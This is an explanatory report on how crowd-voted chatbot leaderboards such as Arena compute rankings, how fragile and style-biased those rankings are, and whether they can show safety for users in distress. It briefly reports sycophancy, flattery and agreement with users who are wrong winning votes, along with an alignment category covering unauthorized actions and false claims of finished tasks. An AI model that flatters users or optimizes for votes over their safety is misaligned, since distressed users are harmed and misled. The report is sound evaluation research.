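# What crowd-sourced preference rankings of chatbots measure, and whether they can identify models that are safe for people in distress

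## How anonymous votes become a chatbot ranking

An arena is a website where people compare the replies of two anonymous chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. The operator pools the votes and publishes a ranking, or leaderboard, of the large language models behind the chatbots. The largest of these sites opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. In a funding announcement, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models.

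Some people write to chatbots while suicidal, self-harming, psychotic, manic or otherwise in acute psychological difficulty. This report calls them users in distress. Whether a high leaderboard rank is a good reason to trust a model with these users depends on what the votes measure. The easiest way to see that is to follow one vote from the prompt to the ranking.

### One battle

The method comes from Chiang, Zheng and colleagues' *Chatbot Arena* (2024). A visitor types a prompt on any subject. The researchers set no questions of their own because they wanted the variety of things that people really ask. The site sends the prompt to two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The platform draws the two models for the visitor, and changes its sampling weights as models arrive and retire (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). In a June 2025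 post, LMArena said that it showed new models more often to gather data on them quickly, and top-voted models more often so that visitors would see good replies.

The visitor reads both answers, may continue the conversation with both models, and then votes with one of four buttons. Two of them name a winner, the third declares a tie, and the fourth says that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The whole comparison, from prompt to vote, is called a battle, and most are brief. In the data that Chiang and colleagues had collected by January 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns and replies averaged 269 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or a few paragraphs.

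Anonymity keeps a famous model's reputation from influencing votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes that people cast while the models are still anonymous count towards the ranking, and the site draws a new pair after every vote, even within the same chat. Chiang and colleagues also used keywords to filter out conversations that mentioned the name of a model or its maker, because the name could reveal which model was answering. Visitors can also compare two models they choose by name, or chat with a single model, but nothing they do in those modes affects the leaderboard.

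Voters choose between two replies instead of marking each out of ten because, as Chiang and colleagues explain, it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading rubric. The same reply can get a seven from one person and a five from another. Almost anyone can say which of two replies they like better, and the choice needs no shared scale. But a choice carries less information than a mark, and each vote is relative to whatever the other model happened to write.

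### From votes to points

A raw win rate would be a poor basis for a ranking, because some models meet stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore fits a statistical model to all the votes together. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model gives each chatbot one number, its coefficient, and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two coefficients. If *a* is the coefficient of model A and *b* that of model B, then

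P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is the base of the natural logarithm, about 2.718. Equal coefficients give a probability of one half. As *a* pulls ahead of *b*, the probability climbs towards 1 and never quite gets there. The same relation looks simpler as odds, meaning the chance of a win divided by the chance of a loss: the odds on A are e^(a − b), so each extra unit of difference multiplies them by about 2.7.

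Nobody can observe the coefficients directly, so a computer searches for the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. For each battle, the formula assigns a probability to the result that occurred, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability, so a confident prediction that turns out wrong gets a large penalty. The best coefficients have the smallest total penalty. Chiang and colleagues also divide the weight of each vote by the probability with which the site drew that pair, since otherwise the most frequent pairings would dominate the scores. A new vote adds one term to a very long sum, but it can shift even the score of a model that took no part in the battle, if that model shares opponents with the ones that did.

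Early versions of the site used Elo ratings, the chess system that adjusts two players' numbers after each game. Chiang and colleagues replaced them with Bradley–Terry coefficients because these serve statistical estimation better, but the chess-style scale survived. An arena score is the coefficient multiplied by 400/ln 10, roughly 173.7, plus a constant that is the same for every model. On this scale a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For a lead of *d* points,

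P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If model A has a score of 1,450 and model B has a score of 1,400, then *d* is 50, −50/400 is −0.125, and 10 to that power is about 0.75. One divided by 1.75 is about 0.571, so the formula predicts that A will win about 57% of decisive votes, or about 400 out of 700.

| Lead in arena points | Odds of winning | Predicted share of decisive votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
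| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

A decisive vote picks a winner. Chiang and colleagues work mainly with these votes and note that their approach extends to ties. "Both are bad" is harder to handle because the voter is judging the two replies against some standard outside the battle, and a formula built only from differences between models has no obvious place for that standard.

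LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes how to add terms to the same equation. Arena uses this for style control, which adjusts for measured features of the replies, such as length and bold text.

Every score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so Arena publishes a confidence interval with it. If the same data-gathering were repeated many times and a 95% interval calculated each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. If the two models above met only each other and A won 57% of decisive votes, the interval for A's lead after 100 such votes would run from about 18 points behind to about 122 points ahead, which is too wide to show which model people prefer. After 10,000 votes, it would run from roughly 43 to 57 points ahead. The real calculation pools battles among all the models and uses a variance estimate that remains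 valid in large samples even where the Bradley–Terry formula fits imperfectly.

Ranks can take this uncertainty into account. In the scheme of Chiang and colleagues, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so a model with the third-highest score may be tied for first. More votes narrow the interval around the estimate of what voters prefer, but they don't affect whether voters prefer the right thing.

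### From a Berkeley project to a company

Chatbot Arena grew out of LMSYS, a collaboration among researchers at UC Berkeley, Stanford, UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) recounts this history in an appendix. By January 2024 the project had gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people on more than 50 models. LMArena described its early staff as "just a handful of PhD students and undergrads".

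In 2025 the project became a company and raised $100 million. That September it began to sell AI Evaluations, a service that gives developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models fare with its users. The company raised another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and in October UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* relayed a TechCrunch report of the next round. In *$100M in eight months*, the chief executive, Angelopoulos, gave the site's totals in June 2026 as more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with over 10 million visitors a month. The company's own figures imply about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, though the conversation total presumably includes direct chats, which have no vote.

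The same post put annualized revenue at $100 million. Constantin (2026) adds in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that this income depends on customer usage and is not recurring. Voters are unpaid, which LMArena presents as a strength because, it argues, they then vote out of genuine interest.

Arena passes some of its users' feedback to model developers and lets those developers test unreleased models under codenames. LMArena has told its users that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained". A vote can therefore help shape future models as well as rank current ones, and developers have a reason to train models to give the kinds of answers voters prefer.

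### Two other arenas

The French government runs an arena called compar:IA, which opened to the public in October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, explain that it exists to collect prompts and preferences in French, a language that is scarce in the public data developers use to train models. By February 2026 it had gathered more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with about 89% of the material in French. As in other arenas, users enter a prompt of their choice, read two unlabelled replies, continue the conversation if they wish, vote, and then see the models' names. They can also react to individual messages, and after the reveal they see an estimate of the energy each reply consumed. Schools and universities use the site widely, which may explain why science and education account for almost a third of its prompts.

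Since November 2025, compar:IA has published a Bradley–Terry leaderboard based on both votes and reactions to individual messages. Termignon and colleagues describe its role as exploratory and educational. They call the positions indicative rather than definitive, because the results depend on who takes part and what those people ask.

Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data to AI developers, publishes another preference ranking, SEAL Showdown. In March 2026 it listed 26 entries, with between roughly 7,400 and 23,800 votes for each. Each rank applies to one version of a model in one configuration, so a single product name can have several ranks. The chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 shared first place with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, while a version of GPT-5.2 set to a medium level of reasoning ranked eleventh.

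### What a vote records

Each vote records that one person, soon after reading two replies to a prompt, preferred one of them or declined to choose. There is evidence that these votes carry information about quality. Chiang and colleagues sampled 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, and asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge them again, blind, using search engines to check the claims. Each battle took them three to five minutes. The crowd agreed with these expert judges in 73% to 83% of cases, while two experts agreed with each other in 79% of cases for one pair of models and 90% for the other.

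That agreement is respectable, but Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between crowd and experts to ordinary voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. A vote records whether a reader liked a reply, and the reader may not have checked whether it was correct. The experts were students fact-checking general prompts, so their agreement with the crowd does not show how a psychiatrist would judge two replies to a message about suicide.

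The votes also don't reflect later consequences. People vote before acting on the advice, and the procedure has no step for revising the vote later. This hardly matters for a restaurant suggestion, but advice to stop taking a medicine or confront a relative may read well at first and cause harm later.

Votes also don't measure absolute quality. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 100 points to every model on the leaderboard would change no prediction. If two replies to a desperate message are both dangerous and the voter picks the more kindly worded one, that win counts exactly as much as a win between two excellent replies. Neither a score of 1,450 nor first place can therefore show that a model is safe enough. Voters can object by pressing the "both are bad" button, but only if they recognise the danger.

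Discussing what might go wrong requires three more terms. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Engagement is how much and how often people use a chatbot, which is different from which of two replies they vote for. Validity is how well a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. An arena score can be sound evidence of what voters prefer but weak evidence, or none, that a chatbot is safe.

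Chiang and colleagues, who built the method, wrote that their study concentrated on helpfulness and "overlooks" safety, and they saw a need for a parallel mechanism to evaluate it. Arena has since added an alignment category to its rankings. The criteria that UA.News lists for it include unauthorized actions, false attribution of statements to sources, and false claims to have completed a task. These criteria have little to do with how a chatbot responds to someone who is thinking of suicide. Arena also advises visitors to leave sensitive information out of their prompts because it may share or publish the conversations, which gives people in crisis a good reason to write somewhere else.

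For a high score to count as evidence that a chatbot helps people in distress safely, the battles would have to include messages like those such people write, or preferences on other subjects would have to predict how a model handles those messages. Voters would also have to favour the safer reply, even when the other one is warmer or more agreeable. The score would have to reflect that judgement even after those votes were pooled with millions of others about code, homework and travel plans. Finally, the version that a distressed person uses would have to behave like the version that won the votes, including late in a conversation far longer than the usual battle.

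## What the statistics of a ranking can and cannot support

A Bradley–Terry score reduces all the votes about a model to one number, which depends on several assumptions. These are that all models lie on one scale of quality, that the odds that one model beats another don't depend on which other models exist, that voters keep the same standards from month to month, and that a tie means two models are about equally good. Researchers have checked these assumptions against votes that Arena released, and each one fails to some extent. The order of the leaderboard is still mostly reliable, but it is less reliable for narrower questions, such as how much better a new version is than the old one, or whether either answer in a comparison was acceptable.

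### One scale, whatever else is on offer

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1, even if nobody has compared A with C directly. This product rule is the two-option form of an axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, which holds that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available.

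The economist Gérard Debreu objected a year later with an example that others have retold with buses. Suppose a commuter is as likely to take a car as a red bus, and the city then adds a blue bus that is identical except for color. Luce's axiom keeps the odds between the car and the red bus even, so if the two buses are equally popular, each of the three options gets a third of the trips. In practice, the blue bus would take trips from the red one, and the car would keep about half.

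Near-copies cause trouble even when only two options are on the table. People who compare two almost identical things judge the few details in which they differ, and the better one wins more consistently than its general appeal would suggest. Language models come in families of near-copies, so Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for the effect in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. Before examining any votes, they labelled each pair as versions of one model, sizes within one generation, other models from the same lab, or unrelated. They then added a multiplier, *k*, to the formula:

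log-odds that A beats B = *k*(*a* − *b*)

The multiplier *k* scales the gap between two models' scores to fit the votes between them. It is 1 for unrelated pairs, and a higher value means that the votes are more lopsided than the score gap implies. With ties excluded, *k* was 1.37 for versions of one model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes of one model and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. A *k* of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. In one pair that differed in size, Meta's larger Llama 3 model beat the smaller one in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% expected from their results against shared opponents.

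The size of the effect depends on how ties are counted. When Bakshi and colleagues counted each tie as half a win for both sides, as Arena does, the multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction, with wider margins of error.

Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can test the product rule but not the full axiom. To test the axiom, the researchers had eight models answer 200 Arena prompts and gave the replies, two or three at a time, to four LLM judges (language models that choose the best reply). When the third option came from a near-copy of one of the other two models instead of an unrelated model, the odds of judges choosing the other model over the copied one rose by about a tenth, as the bus example predicts. But when the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the average shift was too small to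 distinguish from zero. Related models tend to do well and badly on the same prompts, which may explain part of the shift found when all prompts were pooled. The evidence against the full axiom is therefore weaker than that against the product rule.

Correcting for family ties changes the leaderboard little. It moved the average model by 2.2 points and no model by more than 8, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. But on votes that the researchers had held back for testing, the uncorrected scores put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even, measured in log-odds. Developers look at these odds when deciding whether to replace one version with the next. Direct votes between the two versions avoid the problem. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 such votes gave the win rate with a typical error of 3 percentage points.

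### Standards that move

A score pools votes from different months, which assumes that people judged the same way throughout. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tests this assumption on 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Each vote compares two models that did not change, either because the maker had frozen a dated version or because the model's weights were public. If the votes on such a pair change over time, the cause must be the voters, their prompts or the website.

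The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both years for a direct comparison, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The trend held after adjustments for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. It also appeared over time in votes from the same network address, which the study treated as one person, and later newcomers were stricter than earlier ones. The records contain no prompt text, so the study cannot rule out every change in what people asked.

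Preferences between the two replies were steadier. In 2024, which supplied 92% of the votes, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, though the margin of error allows for a change of about 2 points in either direction. In 2023, when there were far fewer votes, its share fell by as much as 9 points in the early months and then partly recovered.

A ranking made from choices between replies can therefore remain valid when voters become harder to please. The share of "both are bad" votes is a less stable measure. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average model from May 2023, yet voters rejected both replies about as often at the end of that period (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%). This is a problem for judging safety from the votes, because "both are bad" is the only one of the four buttons that expresses an absolute judgement.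 A rise in rejections of replies to distressed users could come from worse replies or from stricter voters.

Operators can partly correct for drift in verdicts by keeping some frozen models in circulation and subtracting the drift measured on them. In a test on 18 frozen models, this cut the average monthly rise in rejections from 1.40 points to 0.19.

### What a tie means

In the 2023–24 Arena records, 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", which is too many to ignore. The usual calculation counts a decisive vote as two wins for the preferred model and a tie as one win for each side. A tie therefore pulls the two models' scores together, which makes sense only if a tie is evidence that the models are equally good.

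In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubted that a draw means the two models are equally good. They used three sets of Arena battles: 106,000 between text models, 24,000 between models that search the web and 30,000 between models that interpret images. Draws made up 30–40% of each set, a share high enough to suggest that they include rejections of both replies. Taking the battles in order, the researchers predicted each result from the current ratings before updating them. They ran each of four rating systems twice, once updating after every battle and once skipping the updates after draws.

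Ignoring draws when updating the ratings made predictions slightly more accurate, even though the test still included draws. Accuracy rose by about 1% in relative terms for the Bradley–Terry system and by 3% for Elo. Deleting the same number of battles at random brought no such gain. Accuracy was still low. On the search data, for instance, the Bradley–Terry ratings predicted 46.3% of results correctly with draw updates and 47.3% without them. Always guessing a draw would have been right 30–40% of the time, so even a well-estimated score is a weak guide to any single battle.

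Tang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' scores made almost no difference, though ties were slightly rarer among the most unequal pairs. Bakshi and colleagues found that versions of the same model tied in 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models, and this difference mostly held among pairs with similar score gaps. A tie seems to reflect an easy question or two similar answers more than equal ability. If two models respond to a message about suicide with the same crisis-line number in similar words, many voters will presumably call it a tie. That tie pulls the two scores together even if the models behave very differently later in the conversation.

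### How few votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues at MIT and IBM examined how few of the existing votes would have to be removed for a different model to rank first. Testing every possible set of deletions would take far too long, so they estimated how strongly each vote supports the gap between two closely ranked models and deleted the most influential votes. They then recalculated the ranking, which confirmed every reversal they report. The method can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the result, so each figure is an upper limit on the minimum number needed.

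| Data | Votes or games | Deletions that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, LLM judges | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, expert voters | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

The two votes at the top of the table were defeats for GPT-4-0125-preview, an OpenAI model, against models far down the ranking. One was on a question about packaging Python code, and the other on a request for programming projects to put on a student's CV. GPT-5.1, used by the researchers as a judge, rated the OpenAI model's answer clearly better in both cases. Without those two votes, GPT-4-0125-preview swaps places with its sister model GPT-4-1106-preview. Huang and colleagues are inconsistent about the direction of the swap, but deleting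 a model's defeats can only help it, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have moved up from second. Tamara Broderick, the senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that people who cast such votes may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention.

MT-bench, which had the sturdiest ranking, has 80 carefully written questions, and its human voters were mostly graduate students. Their expertise may have helped, but the questions and the small number of models, only six, probably matter too, because the ranking was also fairly sturdy when LLM judges voted. Rankings are fragile in large part because the top models are closely matched. After the researchers removed every Chatbot Arena battle that involved the second-placed model, it took 38 deletions instead of 2 to unseat the leader. The basketball result also points to close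 competition rather than careless voting, since votes don't decide basketball games.

These are worst cases, which the researchers found by searching for the most damaging votes. When they deleted 1% of the votes at random, the leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials on Chatbot Arena and in all 100 on every other dataset. Ranks that account for confidence intervals are also more stable. Changing the set of models tied for first on Chatbot Arena took 29 deletions. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, audited the same Chatbot Arena votes and needed five deletions to change the leader. In their tests, 30 random changes barely affected the overall order.

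Large leads are more reliable than small ones, as rough arithmetic shows. If a model has 10,000 decisive votes, most of them against opponents of similar strength, deleting one loss to an opponent it was almost certain to beat raises its score by less than a tenth of a point. Two such deletions can decide first place only if the leaders are within about a fifth of a point of each other, and erasing a 100-point lead would take more than a thousand. First place among closely matched models is therefore little better than chance, but a lead of 100 or 200 points is solid evidence that voters prefer one model to the other.

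### How an average absorbs rare cases

A lead can be statistically solid and still say almost nothing about distress, because the score is an average over whatever people ask. The following figures are an illustration, not data. Suppose that two models meet only each other, and that model A wins 55% of decisive votes on ordinary subjects. On messages from people in distress its replies are much worse, and it wins only 10%. Suppose also that every voter recognises the better reply to a distressed user. If distress accounts for 1% of battles, A's overall win rate is

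0.99 × 55% + 0.01 × 10% = 54.55%

Its lead shrinks from about 35 arena points to about 32. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Share of battles about distress | A's overall win rate | A's lead in arena points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.00% | 34.9 |
| 0.1% | 54.96% | 34.5 |
| 1% | 54.55% | 31.7 |
| 5% | 52.75% | 19.1 |
| 10% | 50.50% | 3.5 |

The two models would be tied only if one battle in nine involved distress. If A lost every distress battle instead of nine in ten, it would still lead by about 31 points when such battles made up 1% of the total.

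Readers could not detect the problem from the score, because a model that wins 54.55% of battles on every subject, including distress, gets the same number of points as model A. Even measuring the lead to within 3 points either way, about the size of the penalty, would take some 50,000 decisive votes between the two models. The penalty would be smaller still if some voters preferred the worse reply, which the illustration assumes they never do.

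The same arithmetic affects what developers gain from improving a model. Raising A's win rate on distress prompts from 10% to 90% would increase its lead by less than 6 points, while raising only its win rate on ordinary prompts from 55% to 56% would increase it by 7.

### When a separate ranking would help

A ranking fitted only to the distress battles would show the problem. At a 10% win rate, A would trail by about 380 points. Arena already publishes rankings for particular categories of prompt, so the existing mathematics would suffice. The ranking would also require voters who can recognise the safer reply, a reliable way to identify the relevant battles, and enough votes.

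A small number of votes can reveal a gross failure. If A wins only 2 of 20 distress battles, chance is an unlikely explanation, because two equally good models would produce a result that one-sided against A about once in 5,000 tries. Telling apart models that are closer in quality takes far more votes. The next table gives the number of decisive votes between two models needed to measure a win rate near 50% to a given margin, and the number of battles of all kinds between them needed to get those votes.

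| 95% margin of error on the win rate | Votes about distress | All battles, if 1 in 100 is about distress | All battles, if 1 in 1,000 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 percentage points | about 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| ±5 percentage points | about 380 | 38,000 | 380,000 |
| ±3 percentage points | about 1,070 | 107,000 | 1.07 million |

The 260 direct votes in the simulations by Bakshi and colleagues give a margin of error of about 6 points. If 1 in 100 battles involves a user in distress, collecting 260 distress votes on a pair of models would take 26,000 battles. Few pairs have nearly that many. The study's main analysis used 1.14 million decisive votes on 2,650 pairs, an average of about 430 per pair, of which about four would involve distress. A distress ranking would therefore have to pool votes across many opponents, as the main leaderboard does, and it would have the same bias between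 closely related models. At the same rate, Scale's leaderboard would have between 74 and 238 distress votes for each entry, spread over 25 opponents.

When a category is rare, even a fairly accurate program can fill it mostly with unrelated prompts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 battles are about distress, and a program correctly flags 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 90 battles about distress and 198 others, so fewer than a third of the battles in the "distress" category would concern distress. Model A's win rate in that category would then be about 41% instead of 10%. More votes would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this error, which would make the wrong figure look more certain.

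An operator could avoid the waiting and the sorting by showing voters replies to a fixed set of messages about distress. Collecting a thousand useful votes would then take a thousand battles instead of a hundred thousand. But someone would have to write or select the messages, so the results would depend on that person's judgement of what people in distress say to a chatbot.

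## What vote records show about length, formatting and tone

Two replies to the same prompt can differ in length, formatting and tone as well as content. If those differences affect votes, even a statistically solid lead may partly reflect a model's style. Researchers have looked for this effect in vote records in two ways. Some add measured features of the replies to the Bradley–Terry model. Others have a language model label each pair of replies for traits such as confidence, then check which traits the winners tend to have.

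Under both methods, longer and more heavily formatted replies win more often. Neither can establish why, because a reply's length and layout depend on the model and the prompt and were not assigned at random.

### How style control works

Style control adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula that describe the two replies in each battle. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method to Chatbot Arena with four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headings, lists and passages in bold. If *z* is the difference between the two replies on a feature and *g* is the weight of that feature, the formula becomes

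log-odds that A beats B = (*a* − *b*) + *g*₁*z*₁ + *g*₂*z*₂ + *g*₃*z*₃ + *g*₄*z*₄

Each *z* starts as a proportion, which for length is the difference between the two replies' lengths divided by their sum. Replies of 500 and 520 tokens get a value of about 0.02, while replies of 20 and 40 tokens, also 20 apart, get 0.33. LMSYS then rescales the values so that one unit equals one standard deviation, which is roughly the size of a typical difference. It fits the coefficients and the weights together, using the same penalty for wrong predictions as before.

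The calculation can separate a model's strength from its style mainly because models don't write the same way every time. Suppose a model beats an opponent in 55% of their battles overall, but in 60% when its reply is unusually long and 50% when it is unusually short. That difference helps set the weight for length, and the model's coefficient accounts for the rest of its results. A style-controlled score therefore predicts results when every *z* is zero, meaning the two replies have the same length and amount of formatting.

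### Arena's controls for format and tone

In the 2024 analysis, length had a weight of 0.249. Multiplying a weight by 173.7 converts it to arena points, so a reply one standard deviation longer than its rival gains 43 points. That gives it a 56% chance of winning an otherwise even battle. The table converts all the published weights the same way.

| Feature | Points, all four features together | Points, length only | Points, formatting only |
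|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 43 | 46 | – |
| Lists | 5 | – | 19 |
| Headings | 4 | – | 8 |
| Bold text | 3 | – | 10 |

Formatting seems to matter much more when researchers don't control for length. Long replies tend to contain more lists, so some of the effect of length is then counted as an effect of lists. This makes the weight of any single feature hard to interpret.

The adjustment moved some well-known models far up or down the ranking. Grok-2-mini fell from joint 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from joint 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of ChatGPT-4o stayed first. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to tie it for first.

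In 2025, Arena extended the method to emoji and tone. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) describes the analysis as observational, as LMSYS had the earlier one. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, ignoring the mood of the user's messages. "Neutral" meant calm, factual and unemotional, "positive" meant friendly and supportive, and "very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful.

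Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative replies beat neutral ones in 54% of battles, which Arena attributes to people who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. These raw win rates may overstate the effect of enthusiasm, because newer models may be both more expressive and more capable. But positive tone kept a strong weight in the regression, which adjusts for differences between models. Controlling for tone, emoji and formatting lowered the rankings of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised that of Claude 3.7.

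The win rates pool every kind of prompt, so they don't show which tone voters prefer when the user is in distress. A very cheerful tone that wins votes on a question about holiday plans could well lose them in an answer to a message about suicide.

Style control is now common practice. compar:IA applies it by default, and the ranking data that Arena released in July 2026 included both raw and style-controlled rankings, so a model can have two different ranks on the same day. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* reports that the ranking code is public and that the company has logged changes to its method since July 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) lists loading time, length and formatting among its controls. Loading time is presumably included because people dislike waiting.

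### What wins votes in French

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, used 137,293 decisive French votes from compar:IA's July 2026 release and ranked the 116 models with at least 100 battles each. Zilinskas works for the platform. Because 11% of the conversations continued after the vote, the researchers reconstructed the text that was on the screen when each person voted. They measured readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety as well as length and formatting. For variety, they counted the different words in a 50-word window, divided by 50, and averaged the result as the window moved through the reply, so the reply's length hardly affects the measure.

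The table shows how much a reply's odds of winning change when it is one standard deviation higher than the other reply on a feature. All estimates control for which models wrote the replies.

| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (may be zero) |
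| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (may be zero) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

The final column uses the 127,092 battles that had every measurement. In these battles, the estimate for bold text falls from 20.4% to 11.0% when the formula includes length and language, so the smaller sample does not explain the drop. The 95% intervals are 8.8% to 13.6% for bold text, 5.7% to 10.6% for length and 14.9% to 18.9% for vocabulary variety. Readability and average sentence length added almost nothing.

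An 11% increase in the odds raises the chance of winning an otherwise even battle from 50% to 52.6% (1.11 divided by 2.11). That equals 18 points on the chess-style scale, compared with 14 for length and 27 for vocabulary variety. The figure for length is not comparable with the 43 points from Arena, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardized the raw difference in length between the two replies instead of dividing it by their combined length.

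Presentation helps only slightly in predicting a single vote. The statistical model with formatting alone classified 63.5% of the votes correctly, and adding length and language raised that to 64.2%. But a chatbot's style is much the same in every battle, so a small advantage can affect its rank when its rivals have similar ratings. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 chatbots by at least ten places. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, dropped 48 places, and two Mistral models dropped 35 and 33. GPT-5.3, which is more concise, rose 43. The adjusted and unadjusted ratings still had a correlation of 0.93, so the broad order stayed the same.

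On 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 47th on the public leaderboard with style control off and first with it on. Mistral Medium dropped from 2nd to 28th when style control was turned on.

In the study's health and medicine category, responses with one standard deviation more bold text had 36% higher odds of winning, compared with 22% across all subjects and 39% in requests for advice. The calculation adjusted for formatting but not for length or language. The ordering is tentative because the health and advice estimates come from smaller groups and the researchers sorted prompts into tasks using untested keyword rules. Still, there is no sign in these estimates that voters ignore layout when the subject is their health.

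Formatting was a weaker predictor in longer conversations. After controlling for the other measured features, bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one message and by 3.1% when they voted after two or more. The effects of length and vocabulary variety changed much less. Zilinskas and colleagues hypothesize that readers may rely on layout to find their way around an unfamiliar answer and need it less once they have seen how a model handles corrections and follow-up questions. This remains a hypothesis because the people who chose to continue may have differed from the others in what they asked or how good their first answers were. Only 11% of the votes came after more than one message, so the pooled estimates mostly describe first impressions.

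### Which traits the winners have

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to judge traits that counting words and asterisks can't detect, such as whether a reply flatters the user or hedges its claims. The toolkit prompts Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick which of two replies has more of a given trait, such as friendliness, or to answer that the trait applies to both or neither. It repeats this for 40 traits and compares the answers with the human votes.

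Their measure of the result, called strength, combines two quantities. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotator picks one reply as having more of the trait. The other is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance. Chance agreement here is one half, because the order of the replies is random, so if voters choose the reply with more of the trait in a proportion *p* of the relevant pairs,

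kappa = (*p* − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2*p* − 1

strength = kappa × relevance

Strength runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the trait doesn't predict the votes or almost never applies. In 10,000 English-language Arena conversations from June to August 2024, one reply was more structured than the other in 71% of pairs, and voters chose the more structured one about 62% of the time. Kappa is therefore 0.24 and strength is 0.17. The table shows the same quantities for other traits, with the voters' percentages calculated from the published kappas.

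| The reply with more of this trait | Pairs in which it applied | Voters chose that reply | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured formatting | 71% | 62% | 0.17 |
| Verbosity | 96% | 58% | 0.16 |
| Factual correctness | 30% | 68% | 0.11 |
| Confident statements | 43% | 62% | 0.10 |
| Agreement with the user | 11% | 66% | 0.04 |
| Agreement even where the user is wrong | 5% | 65% | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement of the user's beliefs | 5% | 68% | 0.02 |
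| Compliments on the question | 17% | 57% | 0.02 |
| Friendly tone | 36% | 53% | 0.02 |
| Empathy | 26% | 54% | 0.02 |
| Less harmful content | 6% | 34% | −0.02 |
| A follow-up question at the end | 20% | 43% | −0.03 |
| Refusal to answer | 7% | 13% | −0.05 |
| Admission of limits or uncertainty | 27% | 41% | −0.05 |
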